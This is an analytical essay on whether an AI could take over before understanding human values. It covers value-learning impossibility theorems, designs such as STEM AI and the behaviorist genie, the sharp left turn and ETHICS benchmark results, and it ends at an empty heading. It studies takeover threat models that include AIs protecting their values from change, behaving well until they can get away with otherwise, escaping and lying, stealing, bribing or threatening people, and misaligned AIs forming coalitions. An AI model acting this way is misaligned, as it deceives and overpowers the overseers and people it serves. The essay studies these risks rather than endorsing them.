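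Someone who wants to drug the man has an easier job, because putting the drug in the tea works under all three explanations. To influence a person, an AI needs to know only what he will do in each situation, but to benefit him, or even to tell benefiting him from manipulating him, it has to choose between explanations of his behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that manipulation might consist of pushing people into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. An AI can do that without knowing the reward function, but it can't then check whether it is doing it.

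### Does the simplest explanation win?

The perverse coffee-lover is a silly explanation, and one natural reason to reject it is that it seems needlessly complicated. Scientists use the same principle, Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit their data equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. They then showed that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. For any person at all, these three fit:

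- The planner ignores rewards and outputs the person's policy, and every reward is zero. She has no values.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. Every mistake she makes is then exactly what she wanted, including the payment to the fraudster.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She hates everything she does.

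The proof goes like this:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, whatever it is.
2. One short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns that pair into her policy *π*.
3. Another short instruction or two turns *π* into any of the three absurd pairs.
4. So each absurd pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant.

The constant depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that the few instructions used in their proof be short to write.

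Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a person's true values from their exact opposite. If (*p*, *R*) fits the person's behaviour, so does a pair in which the reward function is −*R* and the planner flips the sign back before using it, and this second pair is more complex by only two minus signs.

The conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair also requires the sensible pair to be noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this but label it a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people must specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the absurd pairs need no such details. Judgements of what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and people change their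 assessments of their own values when the order of the questions changes. So a sensible pair seems to contain a lot of information that the policy does not. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Occam's razor might suffice after all. He thought the argument against it proved too much, since one could use it against physics. Physicists also explain events by a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions. Some absurd pairs are almost as short as the shortest one, such as an empty void plus a law under which exactly the observed events happen, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

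He also found a gap in the proof. The absurd pairs contain the policy, so a program for one of them has to produce the policy. If the shortest way to do that is to write down the person's real values and real planner and run the planner on the values, then the program for each absurd pair contains the sensible pair plus a little extra, and the sensible pair is the shortest of all. The proof doesn't rule this out. The sensible pair may be very complex, but the human brain is messy, so every way of producing human behaviour may be just as complex.

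Armstrong conceded that the formal support for the conjecture was much weaker than for the rest. He defended it by comparing the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into only the person's policy. The file for the sensible pair also unpacks into a large record of where and how badly the person errs, so it must be bigger unless there is some simple way to compute those errors from the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what was in dispute, because under his hypothesis there is such a way. Armstrong agreed that there might be, but took the fact that nobody had found one as evidence against it.

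I would put more weight on the mirror image than either of them did in this exchange.

 

Suppose Kokotajlo is right that the sensible pair is the shortest. The usual formal version of Occam's razor halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit of length. If the two minus signs add 3 bits, the odds favour the person's real values over their opposite by only 8 to 1. If they add 20 bits, the odds are about a million to one. The number of bits depends on the programming language, and observing more behaviour can't change the odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. In physics, rival theories of similar length usually make different predictions eventually, and when they don't, the choice between them rarely matters much. But an AI that served the opposite of human values would be a disaster.

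Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor is not enough, partly because a better theory of the brain may not divide it into a planner and a reward function. Such a theory might have many components, and people would then have to argue about which ones an AI should respect and which it should improve on.

### Modelling mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy version of goal inference and thought it remained wide open.

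The usual way to improve a model is to make it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate that person. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". He didn't expect it to be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, and he didn't expect ordinary machine learning to find it, because predicting decisions accurately doesn't reveal which ones are bad. Asking what the brain is really optimising doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

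He thought simple models of error were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, which fits the success with Google Maps, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well. He therefore accepts much of what Maxwell says about prediction, and doubts only that good prediction would reveal people's values to developers.

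*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a follow-up to the theorem, explains the difference by the purpose of attributing mental states to people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends attributing beliefs and desires because it helps to predict what people will do. A value learner attributes preferences in order to satisfy them, and an attribution that works for prediction may be useless for that purpose.

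### When developers assume a planner

Developers can get around the theorem by assuming a planner. They commonly assume that people usually choose well, and that the worse a mistake would be for them, the less often they make it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions would still fit people's behaviour under this assumption, even with unlimited data.

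Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose each situation *s* carries a bonus Φ(*s*), which a person receives on entering the situation and gives back on leaving it. If *s*′ is the situation that follows *s*, and *γ* is the factor by which she discounts each later step, her reward changes from *R*₁ to

*R*₂ = *R*₁ + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over time the bonuses cancel, except for −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is her starting situation. She can't change that term, so she behaves the same way under *R*₁ and *R*₂, and an AI serving either one would do the same things for her.

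Ambiguity about uncertain outcomes is more troublesome. Suppose a café serves fresh tea half the time and stale tea the other half. A customer who values fresh tea at 2 and stale tea at 0 gets 1 on average. So does a customer who values stale tea at 2 and fresh tea at 0, and both visit the café equally often. An AI that only decides whether to send them there can use either reward function. But if it has learned the wrong one and moves to a café where it can choose the tea, it will order the kind the customer likes less. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever actions have different effects in the new environment than in the old one, the learned reward function can imply any values at all. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, as they do in the tea example.

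*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that many earlier methods could ignore ambiguity because it didn't affect the tasks they were built for, but that it caused problems when researchers moved a learned reward function to a new environment. A takeover would be an extreme change of environment. An AI with that much power could bring about outcomes that nobody has had to choose between, so people's past choices would reveal little about how they would rank those outcomes.

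A slightly wrong model of how people plan can cause as much error as a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where functions 0.5 apart are almost unrelated. They proved that developers who get the discount factor even slightly wrong can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, despite a lot of evidence that they don't. The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that the typical error is large.

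The same kind of limit applies when people study an AI. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments and must now choose between them for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. Even observers who know the AI's goal can't tell which treatment it will choose, though in other cases they can rule some choices out. Developers who hope to learn an AI's motivation from its good behaviour in testing have a harder task, because they can't assume they know its goal.

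### Better data and stronger assumptions

Developers can ask people which of two courses of events they prefer, rather than relying on watching them. Skalse and colleagues showed that such answers can completely determine the reward function for everything that is possible in a given environment. This requires unlimited questions, including comparisons between courses of events of different lengths, and people whose errors become rarer in a particular way as the gap in value between the options grows. How often people err shows how far apart two options are in value, so people who never erred would reveal only the order of the options.

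How well people's comparisons determine a reward function depends on the details of the questions they are asked. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives several cases in which the standard model of such comparisons leaves the reward function undetermined. One case involves tasks that can end early. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step makes no difference when people compare clips of equal length, but it can change whether finishing the task quickly or continuing it for ever earns more reward.

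People may also not yet know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries many kinds of film before finding out that she prefers thrillers. If a recommender assumes only that her choices approach the best ones over time, it can learn to pick what is best for her, but it can't reliably learn how much more she likes thrillers than comedies, or whether she prefers comedies to westerns. If it can also assume that she keeps choosing other kinds now and then, and more often the more she likes them, it can use the frequency of her choices to infer how much she likes each kind relative to the others. This inference is reliable only if the added assumption is true.

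Another approach is to learn the link between behaviour and values from examples. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a system on behaviour paired with known rewards. With enough data, the system is guaranteed to make the best possible guess about new cases without a hand-written model of human error, even if the behaviour is clumsy or consists of gestures. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The guarantee holds only if the new behaviour is the same kind as the training examples. Researchers also need to know the right rewards for those examples, which is easy when a robot arm has to reach a target but much harder when a person is choosing a career.

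### What people say

People also explain their own behaviour. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that somebody who says "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" is giving evidence about both their values and their planner. Armstrong replied that an observer still has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. He is right that speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. But avoiding the theorem's conclusion here would require only the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to lie.

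Mindermann and Armstrong observe that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody can deduce them from observation alone.

An AI could nevertheless learn from observation which assumptions people make, because people constantly write them down. Anyone who reads that the widow "only paid because she was frightened" learns how people separate her values from her mistakes, and an AI can learn to predict such judgements as it would anything else. The data contain no reason to treat those judgements as the right ones, but developers can supply one by telling the AI to use the judgements people would make. Some robotics researchers already do something similar on a small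 scale, describing a task in words and using a model trained on language and images to score the robot's progress.

Maxwell's third premise should therefore add that developers must also supply an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their values. An AI that could predict everything people say could predict what they would call good or bad, so it would have value knowledge even if nobody could turn that knowledge into a reward function. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an AI with a good model of humans would be ignorant of their values. Experiments are needed to find out how much value knowledge language models have. An AI that had learned only from payment records might lack it and still be very good at getting the widow to pay.

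Value identification is harder, because a usable ranking has to cover outcomes nobody has discussed, and people's answers vary with how the question is asked. Christiano's problem also recurs whenever an AI has to do better than the people it learned from. It could ask them which of their choices were mistakes, but some of their answers would also be wrong.

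## Proposed cases in which power comes before understanding

Nearly everything a language model knows about people's values comes from text that people wrote. An AI trained on something else might become powerful and still know very little about those values. Some safety researchers have proposed building such an AI because they thought it would be safer, and their designs come closest to the case of an AI that could take over before it understands human values. The other suggested routes to a takeover mostly involve AIs that understand people fairly well.

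### Systems kept ignorant of people on purpose

Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" would be an AI that is extremely good at understanding material objects and technology but is allowed to model minds only in crude, pre-approved ways. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided discussing what goes on inside the head. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, gives the reasons for wanting one. An AI with a detailed model of its programmers could deceive or manipulate them. If its simulations of people were detailed enough, the simulated people might be conscious and suffer, which alignment researchers call mindcrime. Yudkowsky still expected an AI with these restrictions to be capable of game-changing achievements. He therefore assumed that an AI could be very powerful with little understanding of people, which Maxwell doubted.

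Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and MIRI, made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They worried mainly that an AI's knowledge of people would make its work harder to check. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its bus and rail network, and officials like the result. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about officials, the plan probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what officials like, it may have found a bad plan that looks good, which could be easier to find than a good one. They compare this to a pupil studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which raises the pupil's marks but makes them a worse measure of what the pupil knows.

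Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose one plan in ten is good, and officials approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the plans they approve are then good. If an AI that understands the officials can get 60% of its bad plans approved, only one approved plan in seven is good.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem altogether. Whenever developers reject a plan, debug the AI and try again, they are still selecting for plans that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts less often.

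They also worried about bugs. If a programming error made an AI pursue the wrong goal, it would probably do less harm if that goal involved solving puzzles than if it involved human preferences. One stray minus sign would make an AI that knew what people want most work against it. An AI without this knowledge might still cause a disaster, but it couldn't aim for the outcome people least want.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a similar design called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train it only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure its reasoning stayed within those subjects.

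Hubinger saw two dangers in this. He thought that the most capable STEM AIs would probably come to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and their own survival, which would put them at odds with humans. Developers would rely on inspection to prevent that, but an AI that thought only about approved topics might still build another AI that didn't. The second danger arises even if STEM AI works as intended. It would speed up technology, including the technology for building other AIs, but it couldn't help to align them, because it is safe only as long as it doesn't think about humans. Developers might then face the problem of alignment sooner and no better prepared.

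If a STEM AI took over, it would be a pure example of the ignorance version, but it's doubtful that anyone will build one powerful enough. Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that these systems are hard to use, since somebody has to turn each useful task into a precise problem that doesn't involve people. Precise problem statements tend to leave out something that people care about. A transport network is for people, so an AI can hardly design one without modelling them. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. Keeping an AI from modelling people would also take a lot of work. According to Arbital, a genie would need a reliable way to notice whenever it was modelling a human, or anything that humans had partly caused, and if people had to approve each new topic, they might get a request every second.

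In a comment on the Arbital entry, Christiano called the idea too improbable to be worth thinking about until people had dealt with more urgent matters. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and he doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If developers could control an AI only until it started thinking about people, he would take that as a sign of a deep flaw that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

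Developers have since done nearly the opposite. Kumar and Garrabrant had pointed out that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on human text and video, but the leading companies trained their AIs on text. DeepMind's AlphaFold does excellent scientific work without any knowledge of people, but it only predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2021 conversation, Garrabrant said there was a small but non-negligible chance that AIs without human models could be enough to save the world. Shah answered that he would probably bet against anyone training an AI to reason well about science in general without human models, because learning to reason from humans is much easier than starting from nothing.

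It might also be hard to keep a powerful AI ignorant about people once it had a use for the knowledge. People would resist a takeover, so an AI that attempted one would have good reason to study them, unless its technology were so far ahead that resistance hardly mattered. But it might learn how people fight and what frightens them without learning much about what they value.

A more recent proposal instead tries to remove an AI's motivation while leaving its knowledge intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own and almost no freedom to act, because it could output only its best estimate of how probable something is. Its designers want it to distinguish what is true from what people say is true, since people lie and make mistakes, so it would need a decent model of humans.

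### Agents that learn by trial and error

An AI might also start out ignorant of people because its developers had no reason to teach it about them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to how AGI might work, described such an agent in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). It has three parts that learn. A world-model predicts what will happen, a value function scores the ideas in the world-model as good or bad, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results score well. All three start out random and keep learning after the agent is deployed. The programmers write a separate part that gives rewards, which gradually adjust the value function.

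Byrnes is confident that the design can work because he believes the human brain works more or less this way. The most similar AI programs include DeepMind's MuZero, which in 2019 learned to play chess and Go without knowing the rules in advance. Far more people work on the learning parts than on what to reward, so he expects the rewards to stay very simple, such as points for correct answers to maths problems, until the agents are powerful. An agent trained this way would not work as a consumer product, but its developers could still publish papers about it and raise money.

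Simple rewards can fail to match what people want, but Byrnes spends more of the essay on how the agent's values can fail to match its rewards:

- Different values can fit the same rewards. An agent that loses points for lying may come to dislike lying, or only getting caught.
- The agent can credit the wrong cause. Byrnes tells of a woman who felt butterflies on a date, thought she had found true love, and later discovered that she was coming down with the flu.
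- Values can conflict until one suppresses the others, as when someone who likes both sweets and good health throws out all the sweets at a moment when they aren't hungry.
- The agent can protect its present values from change, much as people leave their phones across the room so that they won't look at them.

The agent's goals can also change meaning as it learns. An agent that wants to do what its programmer wants may start with a simple model of the programmer as someone with one consistent set of wants. Later it learns that people want contradictory things in different situations, and it is no longer clear what its goal refers to. Byrnes imagines an AI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, rethinks what has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

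Most of this supports the repair version. Byrnes writes that developers could have a misbehaving AGI in front of them, reproduce the failure, and still not know how to fix its cause. He assumes a slow takeoff and adds conditions much like those in *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures*, such as the lack of a safe way to test a proposed fix. He also assumes that escaped AIs could do terrible damage even if some other AIs were aligned, because the escaped ones could lie, steal and start wars. He expects a series of worsening accidents that ends in an irreversible catastrophe. One commenter found even this too optimistic, arguing that an AI clever enough to cause a serious accident would also be clever enough to wait until it could win.

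Byrnes's agent begins without any knowledge of human values, and its own values start to form before it knows much about human ones. But Byrnes expects it to learn about them later. He lists "finding human values inside the world-model" among the most promising ways to align the agent, and this approach assumes that the agent will have learned them. Maxwell proposed nearly the same thing. Byrnes complains that nobody has a workable plan for doing it.

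In two 2025 posts called "Foom and Doom" ("foom" is slang for a very rapid increase in an AI's intelligence), Byrnes argued that superintelligence would come from a new, more brainlike kind of AI. It might need no more than about one chip to match a human, and it could appear in a world not terribly different from today's. A critic objected that such an AI would still depend on human industry and would need a long time to automate enough of the economy to do without people. Byrnes replied that it could get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening and tricking them. Whichever of them is right, the AI would have to predict people well before it could take over, so by then it would no longer be as ignorant as it was when training began.

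Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the most serious objection to this case. He accepts that AI might shift towards agents like MuZero, but he expects developers to start from language models, probably using them as components. He thinks a new kind of AI would first appear in a weak version, which people would combine with whatever already worked. He expects somebody to automate big chunks of AI research on a much larger set of machines more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

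Greenblatt also thinks that many alignment techniques would carry over. Byrnes finds it baffling to call the move from MuZero to language models continuous, because he considers the two wildly different from an alignment perspective. Greenblatt replies that the move caused no large break in benchmark scores, and that things can change continuously and still differ in important ways. This seems right, but it makes continuity less reassuring, because scores could rise smoothly through a change of method that made some of the old alignment techniques useless.

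Greenblatt's objection is hard to answer on the narrower question of what the AI would know, because an agent that grows out of a language model has human concepts from the start. Developers now reward AIs for correct answers in maths and programming, much as Byrnes foresaw, but these models have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Simple rewards could still distort such a model's aims, though there is little reason to expect them to erase its knowledge. For an AI to become able to take over before it understands human values by this route, training from scratch would have to overtake training that starts from a language model, which has a large head start, without borrowing from it.

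### The sharp left turn

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) introduced the phrase "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point one team's AI will generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, largely without specific training in them. Humans similarly reached the moon although natural selection had never favoured skill at building rockets. Soares expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same time, because its good behaviour will turn out to have been shallow.

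He expects abilities to generalise better than alignment because the world corrects mistaken beliefs. In every country and every branch of engineering, engineers who get the physics wrong build things that fail, such as bridges that fall down. Nothing comparable corrects mistaken values. An AI that understands the world well but wants the wrong thing will get what it wants, so no failure will show it that its values are mistaken.

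Milder forms of the sharp left turn are compatible with continuous takeoff. Barnett's definition rules out a single AI suddenly threatening the whole world, but Soares's central claim is about generalisation, and a system's behaviour could change abruptly while its abilities improved steadily. For example, an AI that would act differently if it could get away with it may behave well through a long period of gradual improvement, then stop doing so once it is capable enough.

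Soares's version gives little support to the idea that the AI would be ignorant, since he expects it to master psychology, among other fields. It also differs from the roadblock he described in 2017, in which developers could easily see that their system was misaligned. If the AI's good behaviour looks sound until it turns on them, developers know of nothing to repair, which is closer to the scenario Maxwell compared to an undiscovered security hole. They would have a known problem to repair only if weaker systems showed it first. They would then know that their methods were shallow but might still lack deeper ones.

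The argument relies heavily on one precedent, human evolution, so Carlsmith's reply about concepts that models already have before developers shape their behaviour applies here too. The claim is also difficult to test, because a believer can say of any well-behaved system that the turn hasn't come yet. Its one prediction about systems before the turn is that their good behaviour should break down more easily than their competence in unfamiliar situations.

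### Many systems, each too weak to take over

In the 2019 thread, a participant described a takeover that needs no leap in capability. In this scenario, developers can easily build superhuman, misaligned AIs but can't build aligned ones. No single AI is stronger than humanity together with whatever aligned AIs exist. Because none can take over alone, they mostly follow instructions, which makes them very profitable. Each company that deploys another one earns a lot and adds only slightly to the danger. At some hard-to-predict point, the misaligned systems become strong enough collectively to take over, and a cascade of failures leaves a coalition of them in control. The participant also thought the AIs might gain control more gently, by gradually changing human culture until people valued what the AIs preferred.

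The participant called this a tragedy of the commons. Knowing about the danger may not stop it, as a simple example shows. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number of systems from 1 to 10,000, and each owner earns $50 million by deploying one system but would lose $100 billion in a takeover. The first system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a takeover, an expected loss of $10 million, so deploying it is profitable. Each system that runs without incident narrows the possible range and makes the next one riskier. But the expected loss doesn't reach $50 million until the risk is 1 in 2,000, after about 8,000 systems. The chance of getting that far without a takeover is 20%.

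These numbers are invented, and the owners in the example could save themselves if they believed in the danger and either agreed on a limit or had a government impose one. Lanrian thought it more plausible that developers would strongly suspect that most of their AIs were misaligned but have no good way to tell which, which would make it harder to agree on a limit.

The coalition is the weakest step, because AIs that are misaligned in different ways have different goals, and each might do better by siding with people against the others. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate easily by merging their goals into one that they all accept. Byrnes was unsure, because an AI would have to understand another AI's workings well enough to trust it, and it couldn't easily rule out that the other had hidden a backup copy to break the agreement later. A coalition is easier to form if most of the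 AIs are copies of a few models, because copies may share the same goals.

This case fits continuous takeoff better than the others do. It is a version of the repair story in which developers sell systems they can't fix. It doesn't support the ignorance version, because customers won't pay much for an AI that keeps misunderstanding what they want, so the systems that spread would be good at understanding it. An AI that could shift a whole culture's values would also have to know those values very well.

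### Competition against AIs that ask first

Another participant in the thread worried about AIs that compete for power. Those that decide quickly without checking with people would have an advantage, and over time they would gain more power than the rest. An AI can also use extra resources to make copies of itself, which a person can't do, so a small advantage could grow quickly.

Someone replied that this was a real risk but not an alignment roadblock. That seems right, because solving alignment wouldn't remove the problem. Two freight companies could have AIs that both do exactly what their owners intend. If one AI asks a manager to approve each contract and the other signs within a second, the second gets the business, and the first company's owners tell their AI to stop asking. Neither AI has failed, and the first AI's makers could restore the approvals tomorrow if they were willing to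 lose customers.

Competition could still make an alignment roadblock more dangerous. An AI that never asks before acting lacks the safeguard Christiano relied on, so it acts directly on its mistakes about human values. A team that has reached a roadblock and is losing its lead also faces this competitive pressure.

### What the conquistadors knew

Most of these cases assume that a system can gain control without being stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo defended that assumption in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, using three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he ruled the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and he seized strategic ports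 around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can conquer a large region if its technology and diplomacy are somewhat better, even if it starts with very little information. He didn't think weapons were enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guessed, stressing that he was no expert, that the invaders succeeded because they had experience of conquest that their opponents lacked. If that's right, practice at taking over mattered more than knowledge of the people involved, which counts against Maxwell's view.

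Barnett objected that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés did and killed his allies as well as his enemies, and plague played no part in Afonso's victories. But the Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived, so his success is weaker evidence that a small force can defeat a healthy state.

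The small size of the Spanish force is also misleading. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. An archaeologist writing for Oxford University Press (2021) calls it a blatant falsehood that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire through weapons, skill and courage. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war among native peoples pursuing their own political aims. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, was an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades.

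Allies supplied knowledge as well as soldiers. Malintzin, a native woman who interpreted for Cortés, spoke Nahuatl and Maya and learned Spanish. According to HistoricalMX's *Hernán Cortés's translator Malintzin*, when the Spaniards came to the Totonacs, she did not speak their language but knew that they paid tribute to the Aztec emperor Montezuma, so she asked for someone who spoke Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. At times Cortés had to talk through a chain of translators. Other people knew much of what he needed to know about Mexico, and he could use their knowledge without learning it himself.

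Historians disagree about how much the invaders understood. According to Kirkus Reviews, the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov argued that Europeans won because they were better able to grasp that a radically different "other" existed. The reviewer found his book truly original but also saw in it "a fair amount of intellectual hocus-pocus". If Todorov is right, the conquest supports Maxwell's claim that taking over requires understanding, and it also shows that understanding didn't make the conquerors kind.

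Even a conquistador who knew nothing about Mexico had a great advantage over an AI ignorant of people, because he was human. He already knew that people fear death, resent paying tribute and may hesitate to attack when someone is holding their ruler hostage. Kokotajlo credits the invaders with knowing when they could get away with breaking their word and which outrages people would tolerate. With this good but partial model of people, they could predict what people would do under pressure, and they could manage without knowing what an Aztec farmer thought made a life go well. So the conquests are fair evidence that a takeover doesn't require full knowledge of a people's values, but they give little reason to think it could succeed without any model of people.

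An AI with no such instincts, like the agent Byrnes described, might still act on predictions about people that it couldn't have made itself. It could get them from human accomplices or a language model, much as Cortés relied on Malintzin to interpret for him. But if the AI could consult a language model, its developers could too, and they could try to use the same knowledge to align the AI.

Kokotajlo also noticed that the conquerors fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men ended up fighting each other, yet both conquests succeeded. He inferred that AIs might take over even while competing fiercely with each other. He also imagined a conflict in which one human side relies on AI advisers, wins, and finds that the advisers have become the real rulers. Something similar happened to the Tlaxcalans, who helped Cortés bring down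 an empire they hated. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans and took control of them too.

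## Tests of what language models know about human values

When Maxwell made his objection in October 2019, researchers had no good way to measure how much an AI knew about human values in general. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, published a test ten months later. Their ETHICS benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI systems, with more than 130,000 examples in five tasks:

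- Justice: decide whether someone has a reasonable ground for treating a person differently, or for claiming to deserve something.
- Deontology, or duties: decide whether an excuse is good enough, or whether a responsibility goes with a job. If someone asks you to walk their dog, it is a good excuse that the dog went out half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours never walk theirs.
- Virtue: decide whether a character trait fits what somebody did, such as politeness for a man who holds a lift door.
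- Utilitarianism: decide which of two events is more pleasant for the person involved.
- Commonsense morality: decide whether a narrator has done something clearly wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the questions in ETHICS to have clear answers. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short examples, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded any that caused much disagreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and the researchers kept only those on which at least 95% of voters agreed. ETHICS therefore tests moral judgements that few people in those countries would dispute. Indian annotators gave the expected answer to 93.9% of the commonsense questions, so even these judgements vary a little between countries.

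Three of the tasks have strict scoring. A justice question, for example, contains four similar statements, and a model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly, so random guessing would score about 6%. The percentages in the table are from a hard version of the test, which leaves out many questions that models could answer from superficial cues.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-3 (2020) | ALBERT-xxlarge (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
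|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 11.9 | 38.2 | 86 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 9.5 | 37.2 | 76 |
| Virtue | 8.2 | 9.5 | 37.8 | 88 (easier version) |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 88 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 86 |

GPT-3's prompt included only a few example questions, whereas ALBERT-xxlarge, the model with the best average score in 2020, had trained on thousands. The GPT-4 scores come from *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023), which used samples of only 50 or 100 questions. In its virtue task, GPT-4 picked one trait out of five, so guessing would earn 20%.

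Strict scoring exaggerates the improvement. If a model's mistakes on the four statements are independent, ALBERT's 38% for justice means it judged about 79% of single statements correctly, and GPT-3's 12% means about 59%, not much better than tossing a coin. So the best models of 2020 already had a fair amount of this knowledge, and by 2023 GPT-4 judged 96% of single justice statements correctly.

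There are reasons to discount GPT-4's scores a little. ETHICS had been public for three years, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in training. Its justice score was 70% until Rodionov and colleagues showed it similar questions with their answers. Its accuracy also depended on wording, at 95% when asked whether the narrator of a short story had acted acceptably but only 78% when asked whether the narrator had done the right thing. The researchers still concluded that people could stop debating whether AI can learn to predict human value judgements, but warned that predicting them is a long way from acting ethically.

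### A ranking with absurd results

The utilitarianism task was also a small attempt at value identification. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to give every event *s* a number *U*(*s*), so that the resulting function could rank any events somebody described. The model's probability that event *s*₁ is more pleasant than event *s*₂ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂))))

The model RoBERTa-large ordered about 80% of the pairs in the ordinary version of the test correctly. But it scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,000 at 14.9, which implies a 57% chance that the smaller prize is nicer. It scored a cup at 0.2 when it was described as half full and −1.7 when it was described as half empty. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than the narrator being in a severe car accident.

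That last ranking is partly defensible, since the task was to judge how pleasant an event is for the narrator, and a dead narrator feels nothing. But an AI that used this function to choose its actions would be extremely dangerous. A ranking can be right about most ordinary events, and so do well on a test made of them, while being terribly wrong about a few extreme ones. An AI looking for the outcome with the highest score might well find the ranking's worst mistakes.

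### Scores since 2025

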